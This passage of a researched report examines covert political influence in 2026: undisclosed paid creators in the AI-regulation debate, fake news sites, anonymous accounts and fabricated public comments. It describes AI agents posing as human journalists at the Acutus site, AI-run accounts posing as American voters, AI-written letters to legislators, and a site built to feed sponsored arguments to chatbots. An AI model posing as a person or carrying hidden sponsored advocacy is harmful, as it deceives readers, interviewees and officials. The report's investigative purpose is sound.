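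In other cases the creator learns who is paying but has to keep quiet. *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026), a New York Times investigation reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, gives the clearest example. In June 2026 the agency Activate HQ offered a Michigan creator with about 21,000 followers paid work on videos about rising costs. She asked who was paying, and the agency named Majority Forward, a dark-money group linked to a Democratic super PAC. The agency's emails told her that "disclosure is not required", that the posts would carry no paid partnership label and that Majority Forward "will not be mentioned". Majority Forward replied that this language explained the federal election rules and that it had followed them in full. It is probably right about the law, since those rules rarely apply to creators' posts.

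Public filings can omit the creator's name in the same way. Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor of California, hired a digital strategy firm, which hired a second company, which paid the progressive creator Josh Greene through a talent agency. Reporters could trace those payments only because California requires campaigns to report payments to subcontractors. Federal committees that pay through an agency do not have to name the creators, according to Tech Policy Press. Nonprofit spending is even harder to trace, which is partly why some political social media agencies barely appear in federal election records, the Miami Herald reported.

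Sponsorship can also go undisclosed when the sponsor is not trying to hide it. New York City pays creators through marketing agencies to explain voting, health care and sanitation. *Bodega cats, voting rights, and freezing the rent* (Schiffrin, 2026) found that these payments are not transparent and that disclosure in the resulting videos is inconsistent. The city has little reason to conceal that it wants people to vote, so its use of agencies probably explains much of the problem.

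### What sponsors pay and why secrecy suits everyone

Fees vary so widely that an average would mean little. The lowest documented rate is in *An Army of Paid Creators Is Carpeting the Web With Political Content* (Bensinger and Thompson, 2026), which identified more than 100 people whom a progressive group was paying to make videos about affordability. Song promotion and AI product deals are useful commercial comparisons. A creator describes song promotion in Michigan Public's *Was your favorite music influencer paid to post that song?* (2026), and *AI Is So Inherently Popular That Companies Are Paying Influencers* (Plunkett, 2026) covers AI product deals, citing CNBC.

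| Work | Reported pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Videos about affordability for a progressive group | Up to $30 a post | Bensinger and Thompson |
| Political posts by small creators, 2020 to 2021 | About $100 a post | Goodwin and colleagues |
| Song promotion | $300 to $600 a video | Michigan Public |
| Videos in support of mail voting for an unidentified nonprofit | Up to $1,500 | Bensinger and Thompson |
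| Apparently one post for Katie Porter, a candidate for California governor, by a creator with 9.5 million followers | $25,000 | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Support for Steyer by a creator with over 14 million followers | $400,000 in total | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Promotion of AI products | Up to $600,000 | Plunkett |

Sponsors favor small accounts because they are cheap, have little bargaining power and spread the sponsor's risk. One executive told Goodwin and colleagues that ten people with 100,000 followers each might cost the same as one person with 3 million, and would give ten times the chance of a post going viral. By 2026 some firms were hiring little-known people to post nearly identical videos in bulk. One man posing as a struggling Texan called Drew got nearly 3 million views for a video about living costs. He later posted that "all of it was paid for" and that he did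 not live in Texas.

The fullest estimate of what a national campaign costs comes from the Philippines. *Covert political campaigning* (Gaw, Bunquin and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,425 accounts on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and TikTok that campaigned covertly in the 2022 election. It put the cost at $10.9 million if sponsors paid retainers and $27 million if they paid for each post, or roughly $7,600 and $19,000 an account. These figures are modelled because sponsors and creators made their deals informally. Any such estimate depends heavily on the form of payment, which outsiders usually do not know.

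Creators, agencies and sponsors all have reasons not to disclose payment. The song promoter told Michigan Public that creators believe disclosure hurts a video's performance, and that record labels and agencies often ask them not to disclose. TikTok also bans paid political posts, so creators who label them honestly risk having them removed. One creator who received $22,000 from Porter's campaign said they had agreed to put the notice in the comments to get around TikTok's removals, and it ended up in a section that viewers had to click to open. CADE's *New CDT report maps how influencers are reshaping US political messaging* reports that some creators on other platforms avoid the official labelling tools because the tools can trigger automatic enforcement against political advertising.

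Sponsors also face public disapproval. In a July 2026 survey that Linzer and colleagues cite, 48% of respondents said that campaigns should not be allowed to pay creators to promote candidates, even if the payments are disclosed.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested how readily creators would agree to hide payment for political videos. In October 2026 it invented a consulting firm and emailed 60 political creators, offering up to $2,000 for a one-minute TikTok video supporting a congressional candidate's positions, on the condition that they hide the payment. According to Political Wire's *Political Influencers Caught in Sting* (2026), 21 expressed interest without objecting to the condition, while five declined. The headline of NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) describes this as 35% agreeing. That is slightly too strong, since some of the 21 might have backed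 out before filming, but the condition clearly did not put many of them off.

### Build American AI's lifestyle creators

Build American AI, the nonprofit offshoot of Leading the Future, is behind the best-documented creator campaign in the debate over AI regulation. Taylor Lorenz revealed the campaign in WIRED in May 2026, after SM4, the agency running it, invited Lorenz to take part. Several creators who had received similar offers confirmed the details. *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), a press release from The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, includes long extracts from the article. The release's title names companies as the funders, but the network's known donors are individuals.

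The campaign had two phases, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. In the first, creators worked praise for American AI into ordinary posts about family life and productivity. In early April, a creator who posts about family and children's sports explained on Instagram how AI kept her organised and said it was important to keep building it in the US. Another, who posts about motherhood, told her 412,000 followers that investing in American AI would help the country lead in innovation and create jobs. Both marked their posts as advertisements, but neither named Build American AI.

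Followers could therefore tell that someone had paid, but the label did not indicate that the payer was a political group seeking to have Congress override state AI laws. AI companies spend heavily on creators to promote their products, so followers would naturally have assumed that a company wanted to sell an app.

The second phase was about China. SM4 was offering $5,000 for a TikTok video, and a staff member told Lorenz that the client wanted creators to explain "why beating China is so important". One sample message from Build American AI began, "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US", then warned that China could get personal data about the speaker and her children and take American jobs. Many people sincerely hold this view, but the script presents a sponsor's talking point as the creator's own recent discovery, and a viewer would take it that way.

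Build American AI chose its messengers for the same reason organizations use front groups. It had started with "left-leaning female lifestyle and family" creators and planned, according to its briefing document, to add left-leaning political commentators, business and technology figures, and male lifestyle creators. Left-leaning audiences would probably have been quickest to discount a message from a group whose backers include allies of President Trump. According to The Tech Oversight Project, a Republican operative answered WIRED's questions about the campaign.

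It is unclear how many creators accepted the $5,000 or how much the campaign cost. IBTimes UK reported that some turned the money down because they disliked the emphasis on China or did not want to turn lifestyle videos into political messages. The quoted lines contain no mention of a bill and no request for viewers to contact anyone. The campaign seems to have aimed to shape how people feel about AI before they have to think about a particular law.

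### The Urban Legend campaigns

The campaigns that Model Republic attributes to the marketing company Urban Legend ran mainly on X, used right-wing creators and sent readers to articles. Model Republic used tracking codes in the links to sort the posts from the 80-odd accounts into at least two dozen AI campaigns over more than a year, the latest of which ended on November 10, 2026. Most of the roughly 8,000 posts it found with the company's tracking links were about subjects other than AI.

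Urban Legend appears to pay creators per "conversion", which can mean a click, a sign-up or a donation, according to contract terms in an archived 2023 copy of its web application. A sponsor that pays this way owes nothing for a post that nobody clicks, and creators have an incentive to write whatever gets the most clicks. The company needs a trackable link in each post to calculate the fee, and outsiders used those links to count the campaigns. The amount paid per click is unknown.

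The most common messages attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" and insufficiently loyal to the Trump administration, or defended the administration's policy on China and AI chips, including Nvidia's sales there. Most of the rest opposed regulation or supported the industry in other ways. Only three of the promoted articles favoured caution about AI. Urban Legend takes on clients with conflicting aims, so those three may have had a different sponsor.

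Someone may have paid for the articles as well as the posts. Trending Politics, a news site, filed four of its five promoted pieces as "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Lyceum, a site that launched in June 2026, published several unsigned policy editorials in its first two months, and Urban Legend campaigns promoted all of them. Upward News, which sells advertisements written as editorials, ran an unsigned article praising the sale of Nvidia chips to China, and Urban Legend created its first link to the article within two and a half hours. The timing suggests coordination but does not prove that anyone paid for the article. None of the three sites responded to questions, and Urban Legend declined to comment.

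The clients' identities are mostly inferred. The firmest evidence is the one labelled post that named Build American AI. Model Republic connects other campaigns to Innovation Council Action, a dark-money group linked to David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, partly because those campaigns promoted articles by the group's senior policy adviser. The evidence that Nvidia was a client is weaker, because it rests on the company benefiting from the message, and supporters of the administration's chip policy had the same interest. Build American AI is an unlikely sponsor of the attacks on OpenAI, whose president is one of its network's main donors. Model Republic, whose publisher campaigns against AI companies, has much stronger evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns than it has about who paid for them.

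### The Sixteen Thirty Fund and Democratic creators

Creators on both sides of American politics have taken money without disclosing it. Fang (2025), an independent journalist, describes conservative creators who accepted payment to oppose restrictions on soda. The most prominent Democratic example is Chorus, a nonprofit network of creators that launched publicly in November 2024, days after the presidential election. Brian Tyler Cohen, a progressive YouTuber, founded it with people from the creator agency Good Influence, according to Current Affairs' *How Top “Progressive” Influencers Compromised Their Independence*.

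In August 2025 Lorenz reported in WIRED that the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a large dark-money group aligned with the Democrats, was the undisclosed funder of a publicly known Chorus programme that paid creators every month. The contracts barred creators from revealing the arrangement. ComplianceHub.Wiki puts the top payment at $8,000 a month. According to an opinion piece in Evie Magazine, creators called the coverage a smear and defended non-disclosure agreements as normal practice.

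A sponsor that pays creators monthly can influence what they publish without dictating any particular video. The creators could truthfully say that nobody had written their scripts, but anyone who depends on the next payment has a reason to avoid criticising the sponsor. Followers cannot notice a video that a creator decided not to make. If the contracts said what WIRED reported, the Chorus payments count as undisclosed paid advocacy, because followers could not learn who was funding the political commentary they watched.

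The evidence here is more direct than in the Urban Legend case, because Lorenz had seen the contracts, while Model Republic had to work backwards from links. The programme concerned Democratic politics in general and had no particular connection to AI.

### Groups that want stricter AI rules

Groups worried about advanced AI also pay creators, and they are fairly open about it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes several of their programmes. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One of its paid collaborations with a creator got 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of Hank Green's science channel SciShow got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects about AI safety, and its application form gives a planned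 budget of $100,000 a month, enough for 20 videos at Build American AI's reported rate.

Other programmes pay in kind or set conditions on a creator's output. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, at least some of whom had never covered the subject before. It required them to devote 60% of their posts in that time to AI's effects on society. Fellows could meet the quota with videos about jobs, without predicting catastrophe, so the rule controlled the subject more than the opinion. A second Berkeley programme, Plz Don't Kill Us, offered up to 100 creators free housing and food in return for daily short videos about the risk that AI wipes out humanity, according to Winsome Marketing's *Grimes, AI Doom, and a Berkeley Residency*. This condition controls the message more tightly because its premise is that the risk is real.

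These sponsors put their names to their programmes. ControlAI discussed its sponsorships with a newspaper. Asked about the SciShow episode, Green said that he wanted to expose viewers to a variety of views and that he leans towards thinking it "silly" to expect AI to kill everyone. But applying the same standard to both sides also requires asking what viewers saw. Someone who comes across a fellow's video on TikTok does not know about the 60% rule unless the video mentions it, and a public application form helps that viewer no more than a super PAC's filings would.

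At least one campaign for tighter AI regulation resembles the bulk posting that other political groups use. Bensinger and Thompson report that the campaign paid ordinary people to call for tighter regulation in 2026, and they group it with the affordability videos. Unlike Build American AI, its sponsor has not been publicly identified, so it is not publicly known whether the campaign had any connection with Public First or the AI safety nonprofits.

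### The creators' defence

Creators who take political money usually say that they accept it only to promote views they already hold. Greene, who has nearly 800,000 followers, told the New York Times that he turns down offers every day from people he disagrees with. A marketing executive whom Goodwin and colleagues interviewed also insisted that "influencers cannot be bought into having opinions", or at least not the ones people actually follow.

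This is partly true. A creator with known political views would lose followers by switching sides for a fee, and most of the creators in those interviews had posted about politics without payment. Several people who received the Build American AI offer refused it. But Semafor reported that Rob Flaherty, who ran digital strategy for Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, said some creators had asked for thousands of dollars for an endorsement and threatened to back Donald Trump if they did not get the money.

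Even when creators are sincere, the fee affects which of their opinions they turn into videos, and how often and when they post them. A strategist in the same interviews conceded that money can bring in people who were not politically active, and that a sponsor's expectations can affect how creators who need the income present their beliefs. The parenting creators whom Build American AI hired may well want the US to lead in AI, but they probably would not have told their followers so that month without the fee.

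Greene's record shows why the label matters even if the defence is true. He criticised Steyer at first, later came to see him as the most viable candidate, and received $21,500 from Steyer's campaign. Greene disclosed payment on the three videos he says the fee covered, so their viewers could decide how much the money had mattered. He did not disclose payment on at least five videos promoting Chuck Park, a congressional candidate in New York whose campaign paid him $300.

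The defence fails for much of the bulk work, where the script includes the speaker's personal circumstances. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a woman from Missouri who promoted Steyer in California's primary, then complained about the cost of living "here in Michigan" while urging people to vote in that state's Senate primary, and then talked about affordability in Wisconsin. Even if she believed what she said about prices, she was not the local voter she appeared to be.

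Undisclosed sponsorship also harms unpaid creators. Linzer and colleagues observe that commenters now regularly accuse creators of taking money for posts that nobody paid for, and a creator without a sponsor cannot easily disprove the accusation.

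## Invented news outlets and accounts

Creators can refuse a sponsor's offer, ask who is paying or, like Taylor Lorenz, write an article about it. A sponsor can avoid those risks by inventing the messenger. Language models can now do the writing, so even a whole staff of invented reporters costs very little to run. But an invented messenger starts with no audience or reputation. Some operators make up for this by imitating a news outlet, and others by creating many accounts that look like a crowd of real people.

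### The Wire by Acutus

The Wire by Acutus, a news site, launched on December 29, 2025 and published 94 full-length articles in under four months. Its operators billed it as "expert-sourced journalism" but named no owner, editor or reporter. In April 2026 Michael Chen, supposedly an Acutus reporter, emailed Nathan Calvin of Encode to request an interview about an AI bill in Tennessee. The email already included the article's title, offered only a written exchange and came from a generic address. Calvin forwarded it to Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project. Johnston found no trace of a Michael Chen at Acutus, and published the results of a wider investigation in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*.

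The site's operators left parts of their editorial software in code that every visitor's browser downloads. A public address on the site also returned the full article database, including a record of how each piece was made. Johnston used both to work out the production process. The order of the steps is partly a guess, but the labels and timestamps come from the site.

Someone first fills in a form to create a topic. One field, "AI Background Context", holds material for the AI to use when it writes questions and the story. Another holds questions that the "AI interviewer" might ask. A sponsor's arguments could enter the article through this form, before anyone has been interviewed.

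The software then appears to contact people for comment under a reporter's name. The code refers to a "reporter agent" that submits interviews, which would explain why Calvin could not have a phone call. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, received an email from "Michael Chen" in February about "escalating anti-AI radicalism", according to its *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*. Joseph Fuller, a Harvard Business School professor, answered questions and wrote on LinkedIn that Acutus was the work of independent journalists. Many other quotations came from existing web pages. Some were attributed to unnamed Republican strategists and Senate staff whose remarks suited the article's argument, and Johnston suspects that the operators typed those in.

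Next, the operator presses a button marked "Generate Story Draft", and can press "Regenerate" to get another version. The AI checks the draft's quotations, sources, facts and house style, and proposes corrections that a person apparently accepts or rejects. The median time between settling the first flagged problem and the last was 44 seconds, and the operator typically published 10 seconds later. These times exclude any time someone spent reading the draft before settling the first flag. Operators published 42 of the 94 articles while the software's overall verdict was still "needs_revision".

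The operators also offered every article free to other publishers as a wire service. A newspaper that reprinted one would have put its own name on the article, but Johnston gives no example of this.

An AI-text detector classified 69% of the articles as fully AI-generated, another 28% as partly AI-generated, and the remaining three articles as human-written. Detectors make mistakes, but some of the site's own records also suggest AI use, since they store the "aiOriginalText" of a passage next to a suggested edit.

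### News production for hire

Only about 15% of the articles, roughly 14, were about AI. Others favoured the pharmaceutical industry, cryptocurrency, property trade groups, cinema owners, natural gas and several Republican Senate campaigns. Johnston judged that more than a third of the site's output read like paid advocacy for a particular interest. He argued that the subjects shared no editorial outlook but might reflect a public relations firm's client list.

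If that is right, Acutus could sell several clients what looked like independent coverage. Covering a mix of subjects would also have helped to hide this, since a site that wrote only about AI laws would look like a campaign. However, Johnston produced no contract or invoice, so the claim that clients paid for coverage is inferred from the articles' content and timing. For example, an article attacking pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that negotiate drug prices for insurers, appeared ten days before President Trump signed a law restricting them. The drug makers' trade group, PhRMA, had lobbied for that law, and the article's internal source log listed "PhRMA statements". But PhRMA's position was public, and a writer could have used its statements without being paid.

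Paid-for news sites existed long before language models could write their stories. Columbia Journalism Review published an investigation by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, into Restoration News, a conservative outlet that political donors openly fund. The outlet's stories spread through Metric Media, a partisan pay-for-play network of more than a thousand US news sites. Restoration News has named writers whom readers can look up and criticise, whereas Acutus did without writers.

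### Who was behind Acutus

Several details connect Acutus to Patrick Hynes, the president of Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to Acutus, and Hynes had written or reshared two of them. Hynes is based in New Hampshire, and Acutus covered New Hampshire and Maine unusually often. One article quoted Hynes, speaking for Novus, in praise of the New Hampshire governor's housing policy. Acutus articles also included the positions of PhRMA and the New Hampshire Home Builders Association, both of which are on Novus's public client list. In 2010, Hynes co-founded a news site with other Republican operatives.

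Each of these facts has an innocent explanation, since publicists share articles they like and give quotations to any outlet that asks. Together, the facts make Novus the most likely operator, but none of them establishes who owned the site.

The next two links are documented. Novus's website names Targeted Victory, a Republican consultancy, as a client, and Targeted Victory's chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded Leading the Future. These links show that the firms do business with each other, but not that the business included Acutus, since Targeted Victory could have hired Novus for something else.

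In a reply quoted by Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, Leading the Future said that it did not use Acutus and had not known of it, but that "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge", and that it had ended the vendor's engagement. This is stronger evidence than anything in the original investigation, because the super PAC concedes that one of its own contractors used Acutus. The super PAC did not name the contractor or specify whether the contractor used Acutus for Leading the Future or for another client. Obsolete also wrote that Build American AI had been paying a contractor that used AI journalists to smear critics, but the super PAC's statement does not establish that Build American AI was the paying client or that anyone ordered the attacks.

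The link to OpenAI is weaker still. Johnston wrote that OpenAI's super PAC "may be using" Acutus, and elsewhere that the company itself "now appears to be funding" such a site through super PACs and public relations firms, but he documented no payment from OpenAI. Landymore, in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, called the connections circumstantial and got no response from the company before publication. In May an OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that the company had given neither Leading the Future nor Build American AI "funding or any other support". The statement can be true even if the contractor was working for Leading the Future, because OpenAI treats Greg Brockman's gifts to the super PAC as personal.

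Leading the Future's spending reports are unlikely to show who paid whom. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis, the network had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations by late October. According to Campaign Legal Center's complaint, this practice hides the real suppliers.

In August, Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* reported that Acutus was still online but had published nothing since Johnston's article. The sudden stop suggests that the operators did not want to defend the site in public, but it does not show who they are.

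### Doomer Daylight and other anonymous accounts

Doomer Daylight is an anonymous X account that attacks "doomers", a mocking name for people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe. Johnston lists it with Moffatt, Nathan Leamer and Chris Lehane among the operatives linked to Leading the Future who make the same arguments as Acutus. He also says the same political operation targeted him through an anonymous account, using AI-generated posts to make it look as if ordinary people opposed OpenAI's critics.

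Shared arguments are poor evidence of a shared sponsor, because many people dislike AI safety campaigners without being paid to. Johnston, who investigated the operation, is also one of its targets. The case that a sponsor was behind Doomer Daylight is therefore much weaker than the case that a contractor used Acutus, which Leading the Future has conceded.

In June, Lorenz and Johnston connected Build American AI to two more X accounts, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer", which seemed to be on opposite sides. Two weeks before an attack on Sam Altman, according to their description quoted in Obsolete, John Doomer answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the phrase "we don't call 911". In other posts, the account claimed that an AI apocalypse was less than a year away and boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage their data centres' cooling.

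A fake opponent can do more damage than a fake supporter, because its violent posts can be used as evidence against real opponents. Acutus had blamed the rhetoric of journalists and grassroots organisers for violence against OpenAI, and people associated with the super PAC had made a similar argument about the attacks on Altman. If Build American AI paid for John Doomer, its network was producing the same kind of language it condemned. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* presents the funding as fact in its headline. But a connection to an account does not prove that the sponsor approved each post. The lint and other oddities also suggest that whoever ran John Doomer may have meant it as parody, though readers who took it for a real activist would have got the same impression either way.

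### An earlier network of invented voters

Researchers at Clemson University described a similar use of AI in *Digital Yard Signs*, their analysis of a network of fake accounts on X around the 2024 election. The AI-run accounts posed as conservative Americans and took positions on seven political races and two issues. They supported a voter ID law and attacked a World Health Organization treaty. They mostly posted opinions and rarely outright falsehoods, so fact-checking would have caught little, but they misled readers about how many people held those opinions.

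Acutus sought credibility by imitating a news outlet whose reporters had supposedly checked the facts, while the Clemson accounts posed as neighbours, whose individual posts needed no authority. Few people engaged with these posts, but they appeared as replies in real conversations, where users who had never heard of the accounts could see them. Acutus had no comparable way to reach readers.

### Do such sites need readers?

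Plagiarism Today argues that Acutus was a "dismal failure". The site had almost no traffic or social media engagement, its articles were poor, and its source code gave it away. Better AI could improve the writing, but people would still have to give a site a subject, a design and a reason to visit. The judgement on Acutus is hard to dispute. Plagiarism Today considers AI-generated images and video on social media a more effective way to sway opinion, and sees a much bigger threat in established media companies that publish dubious AI-generated content.

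Other operators have paid to reach an audience. Tharp (2026), in *To persuade voters, campaigns and PACs make their own news brands*, found that the Senate Republicans' main super PAC and its dark-money affiliate had spent over $1.3 million in 90 days on Facebook advertisements attacking Democrats through pages posing as news outlets. The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election* (2026) describes a right-leaning site that circulates its videos on social media and shares the Courier name with an established Armenian newspaper, whose owner had never heard of the site until a reporter called.

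Foreign operations also show that invented outlets can find an audience. According to the security company Recorded Future (2024), a Russian network called CopyCop copied and altered news articles within 24 hours and republished them under the names of more than 1,000 invented journalists. Recorded Future (2025) reported that CopyCop was running its own language models and that its content regularly drew high engagement from real users. Pro-Russian influencers helped its sites, whereas Acutus had four posts on X.

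Acutus may have been intended for AI systems as well as people. Its operators gave specific AI companies' crawlers permission to read the site and added a file summarizing its contents for language models. The file described Acutus as "independent journalism" with a "zero-hallucination editorial standard". A chatbot that relied on the site could repeat a sponsor's argument to someone who had never visited it and so could not notice the missing bylines. The risk is probably greatest for obscure subjects, such as a single state's AI bill, because a chatbot has fewer other sources.

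This is possible, but no case has been documented so far. Johnston gives no example of a chatbot repeating an Acutus article, and Google searches returned almost nothing about Acutus beyond the site itself. The files show that someone prepared the site for AI systems, or used a template that did. Some operators work much harder to be found. DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* describes how a Russian operation that impersonates news sites uses keywords, links from other sites and page descriptions to appear in search results.

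Acutus's emails could also do harm, even if nobody read its articles. John Sherman, an AI safety advocate and former broadcast journalist, had suggested on a podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI. Acutus contacted every client listed by Sherman's video production firm, which had nothing to do with the podcast, and asked whether they knew of the remark and planned to keep working with the firm. Its article then named the clients and reported that one had "privately indicated" that it no longer worked with the firm.

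## Manufactured letters and comments to officials

Acutus published articles that hardly anyone read. A sponsor doesn't need readers if it writes directly to the officials who will decide, using the names of their constituents. Officials tend to trust such messages because hearing from the public is part of their job and they rarely have time to check who wrote them.

### How public comment works

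Congress often passes laws in broad terms and leaves federal agencies to write the detailed rules. An agency generally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone, and consider them before issuing the final rule. Most agencies post the comments on a public website, regulations.gov, according to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026). Many state and local bodies follow similar procedures.

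An agency may adopt a rule that most public commenters oppose if the law allows it and the agency gives adequate reasons. If someone sues, the court looks at whether the agency answered the significant objections, and it matters little how many people raised them.

Large numbers of comments can still help a sponsor. An official who already favours an outcome can cite thousands of supportive comments as proof of public backing, and elected board members may treat them as a sign of how the next election will go. Staff also have to process every submission. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) gives the example of a recent federal standard for fine-particle pollution, where changing one number took the agency three years and required it to work through 700,000 comments. A sponsor that wants to delay a rule therefore benefits from mass comments even if they persuade no official.

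### The supply chain of a fake comment

Unions, churches, environmental groups and companies all ask supporters to send officials prepared messages, and most senders mean what they send. A comment is fake when the person named on it never agreed to it. A comment from a willing sender can be part of an undisclosed campaign if neither the sender nor the official knows who paid to organise the campaign.

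Fake letters and comments usually come through a chain of contractors. The sponsor, often a trade group, hires a campaign firm, which writes the message and sets a target for the number of comments. The firm hires a subcontractor to find people to sign. Many subcontractors are lead generators, companies that collect contact details through advertisements and prize draws and sell them to marketers. The subcontractor is supposed to show people the message, ask whether it may submit a comment in their name and record their consent.

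A lead generator already holds many names and addresses, so it can fabricate people's consent instead of asking for it. The campaign firm receives a spreadsheet that looks the same either way and submits the comments in bulk. Each company can later say that it relied on the contractor it hired.

A chain of this kind operated in the 2017 fight over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not block or slow particular websites or charge for faster delivery. According to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*, two companies, one of them a political consultancy, acted as intermediaries between the industry group Broadband for America and the small Californian advertising firm that was supposed to find willing commenters. The advertising firm said its advertisements had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to submit comments, but none of them had agreed.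 The firm had copied about 1.4 million names and addresses from records that hackers had stolen and posted online in 2016. Most of the rest came from a list it had supplied for a different proceeding a year earlier. BuzzFeed News had identified the firm as LCX Digital in a 2019 investigation, which also named an intermediary, Media Bridge.

### The 2017 net neutrality comments

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received a record number of comments, more than 22 million, on its proposal to repeal the Obama-era net neutrality rules. New York Attorney General Letitia James spent years tracing them and published the results in May 2021. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reported that nearly 18 million were fake.

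| Origin of the comments | Position | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign funded by Broadband for America | For repeal | 8.5 million, all fake |
| One 19-year-old in California | Against repeal | 7.7 million, all fake |
| Unidentified source, many with foreign postal addresses | Against repeal | 1.6 million, all fake |
| Everyone else | Both | Over 4 million |

More of the fakes therefore opposed repeal than supported it. One person with software produced most of the fakes opposing repeal, and nobody has shown that any organisation paid for them. An industry with a direct financial interest paid for the fakes supporting repeal. It spent $4.2 million on them through Broadband for America, or about 50 cents each. The campaign also sent half a million fake letters to Congress.

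According to internal documents that James obtained, the organisers of the industry-funded campaign wanted to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. Pai already opposed the rules, so the comments only had to make his decision look popular.

James concluded that the organisers had hidden the industry's role and ignored warning signs, but she found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud", so she decided that they had not broken New York law. The penalties fell on the subcontractors. Three lead generators, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, agreed in 2021 to pay more than $4.4 million and change their practices. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient agreed to pay a total of $615,000 in a second round. LCX and its principals owed $500,000 of this, while Lead ID, which had also fabricated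 consent for 1.5 million people, owed only $30,000.

The two rounds of penalties total more than Broadband for America spent on the comments, though some of the money was for other campaigns. The penalties do little to discourage sponsors, because the sponsor paid none of them and got the comments it wanted. A company that hires through several layers is also less likely to have the direct knowledge that would make it liable.

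The same firms had also worked on other campaigns. LCX fabricated responses used for about 900,000 comments to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the federal bureau that manages offshore energy. Across all the campaigns James examined, lead generators produced more than 1 million fake comments in other rulemakings and more than 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions to officials. The net neutrality campaign attracted an investigation because the number of comments was absurdly high, while the smaller campaigns were discovered only because investigators were already looking at the firms.

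### The forged letters of 2009

A forger who writes to a legislator needs far fewer names, provided they belong to people the legislator trusts. In June 2009 the House was about to vote on a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions. Tom Perriello, a first-term Democrat from Virginia, received forged letters opposing it on the letterheads of local organisations, including a Hispanic community network and a branch of the NAACP, the civil rights group. Two Pennsylvania Democrats, Kathy Dahlkemper and Chris Carney, also received forgeries. There were about a dozen letters in all.

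The letters came from Bonner & Associates, a Washington firm that specialised in organising grassroots support. It was working for a public relations company, the Hawthorn Group, whose client was the American Coalition for Clean Coal Electricity. Bonner blamed a temporary employee and dismissed him. A House select committee investigating the forgeries heard that the coal group had learned of them before the vote, but the three members did not find out until afterwards.

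The bill passed the House by 219 votes to 212 and later died in the Senate. Perriello voted for it despite the letters. Dahlkemper and Carney voted against it, but both represented districts where it was hard to win support for a climate bill, so their votes do not show that the forgeries worked. The seven-vote margin does show why a sponsor might bother with so few letters.

### What AI changes

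Language models have made it cheap to vary the letters in a campaign. A campaign used to choose between sending thousands of copies of the same letter, which staff could spot and set aside, and paying people to write different ones. A model can now give every sender a different argument, tone and family circumstance, which makes the campaign harder to trace by its repeated wording. This solves only part of a forger's problem. The expensive step in 2017 was getting people's consent, which the lead generators faked without AI.

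Kreps and Kriner (2023), in *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation*, tested whether legislators' offices would treat AI-written letters as real ones. In 2020 they asked politically engaged students to write letters to state legislators on six issues, including gun control, abortion, policing and taxes, from left-wing and right-wing positions. They used GPT-3, an early language model, to write more letters of the same kind. They sent 32,398 emails to 7,132 legislators, choosing at random who received which, and counted the replies.

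Legislators answered 17.3% of the human-written emails and 15.4% of the AI-written ones. The gap was statistically significant because there were so many emails, but it was small, and on three of the six issues there was no detectable difference. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-3, so the gap would probably be smaller or gone today.

A reply shows that a legislator's office did not dismiss the email as spam or a fake, but not that the legislator read it or gave it any weight, since staff answer much of this mail with standard text. A reply can also expose a forgery. E&E News, an energy news service, reported in 2025 that two North Carolina county commissioners had answered emails supporting a gas pipeline and found that the supposed authors had not sent them and knew nothing about them. CiviClick, the company involved in producing those emails, also ran the best-known recent campaign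 of this kind.

### Southern California's gas-appliance rules

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In 2025 its staff proposed two rules to shift sales of furnaces and water heaters from gas to electricity. Manufacturers would have had to raise the electric share of their sales to 30% by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and pay a fee on each gas appliance they sold. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. On June 6 its board rejected them 7 to 5.

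The board had received more than 20,000 emails against the rules, when most agenda items attract only a handful of comments. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in February 2026 that they had come through CiviClick, which advertises itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy. Matt Klink, the public affairs consultant who had hired the company, said in a sponsored trade magazine article that CiviClick had guaranteed a number of messages and met its targets early, and that the platform "made the ultimate difference". The company's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said it had contacted more than half a million people from its own database. If each sender wrote once, about one in 25 of those people would have taken part.

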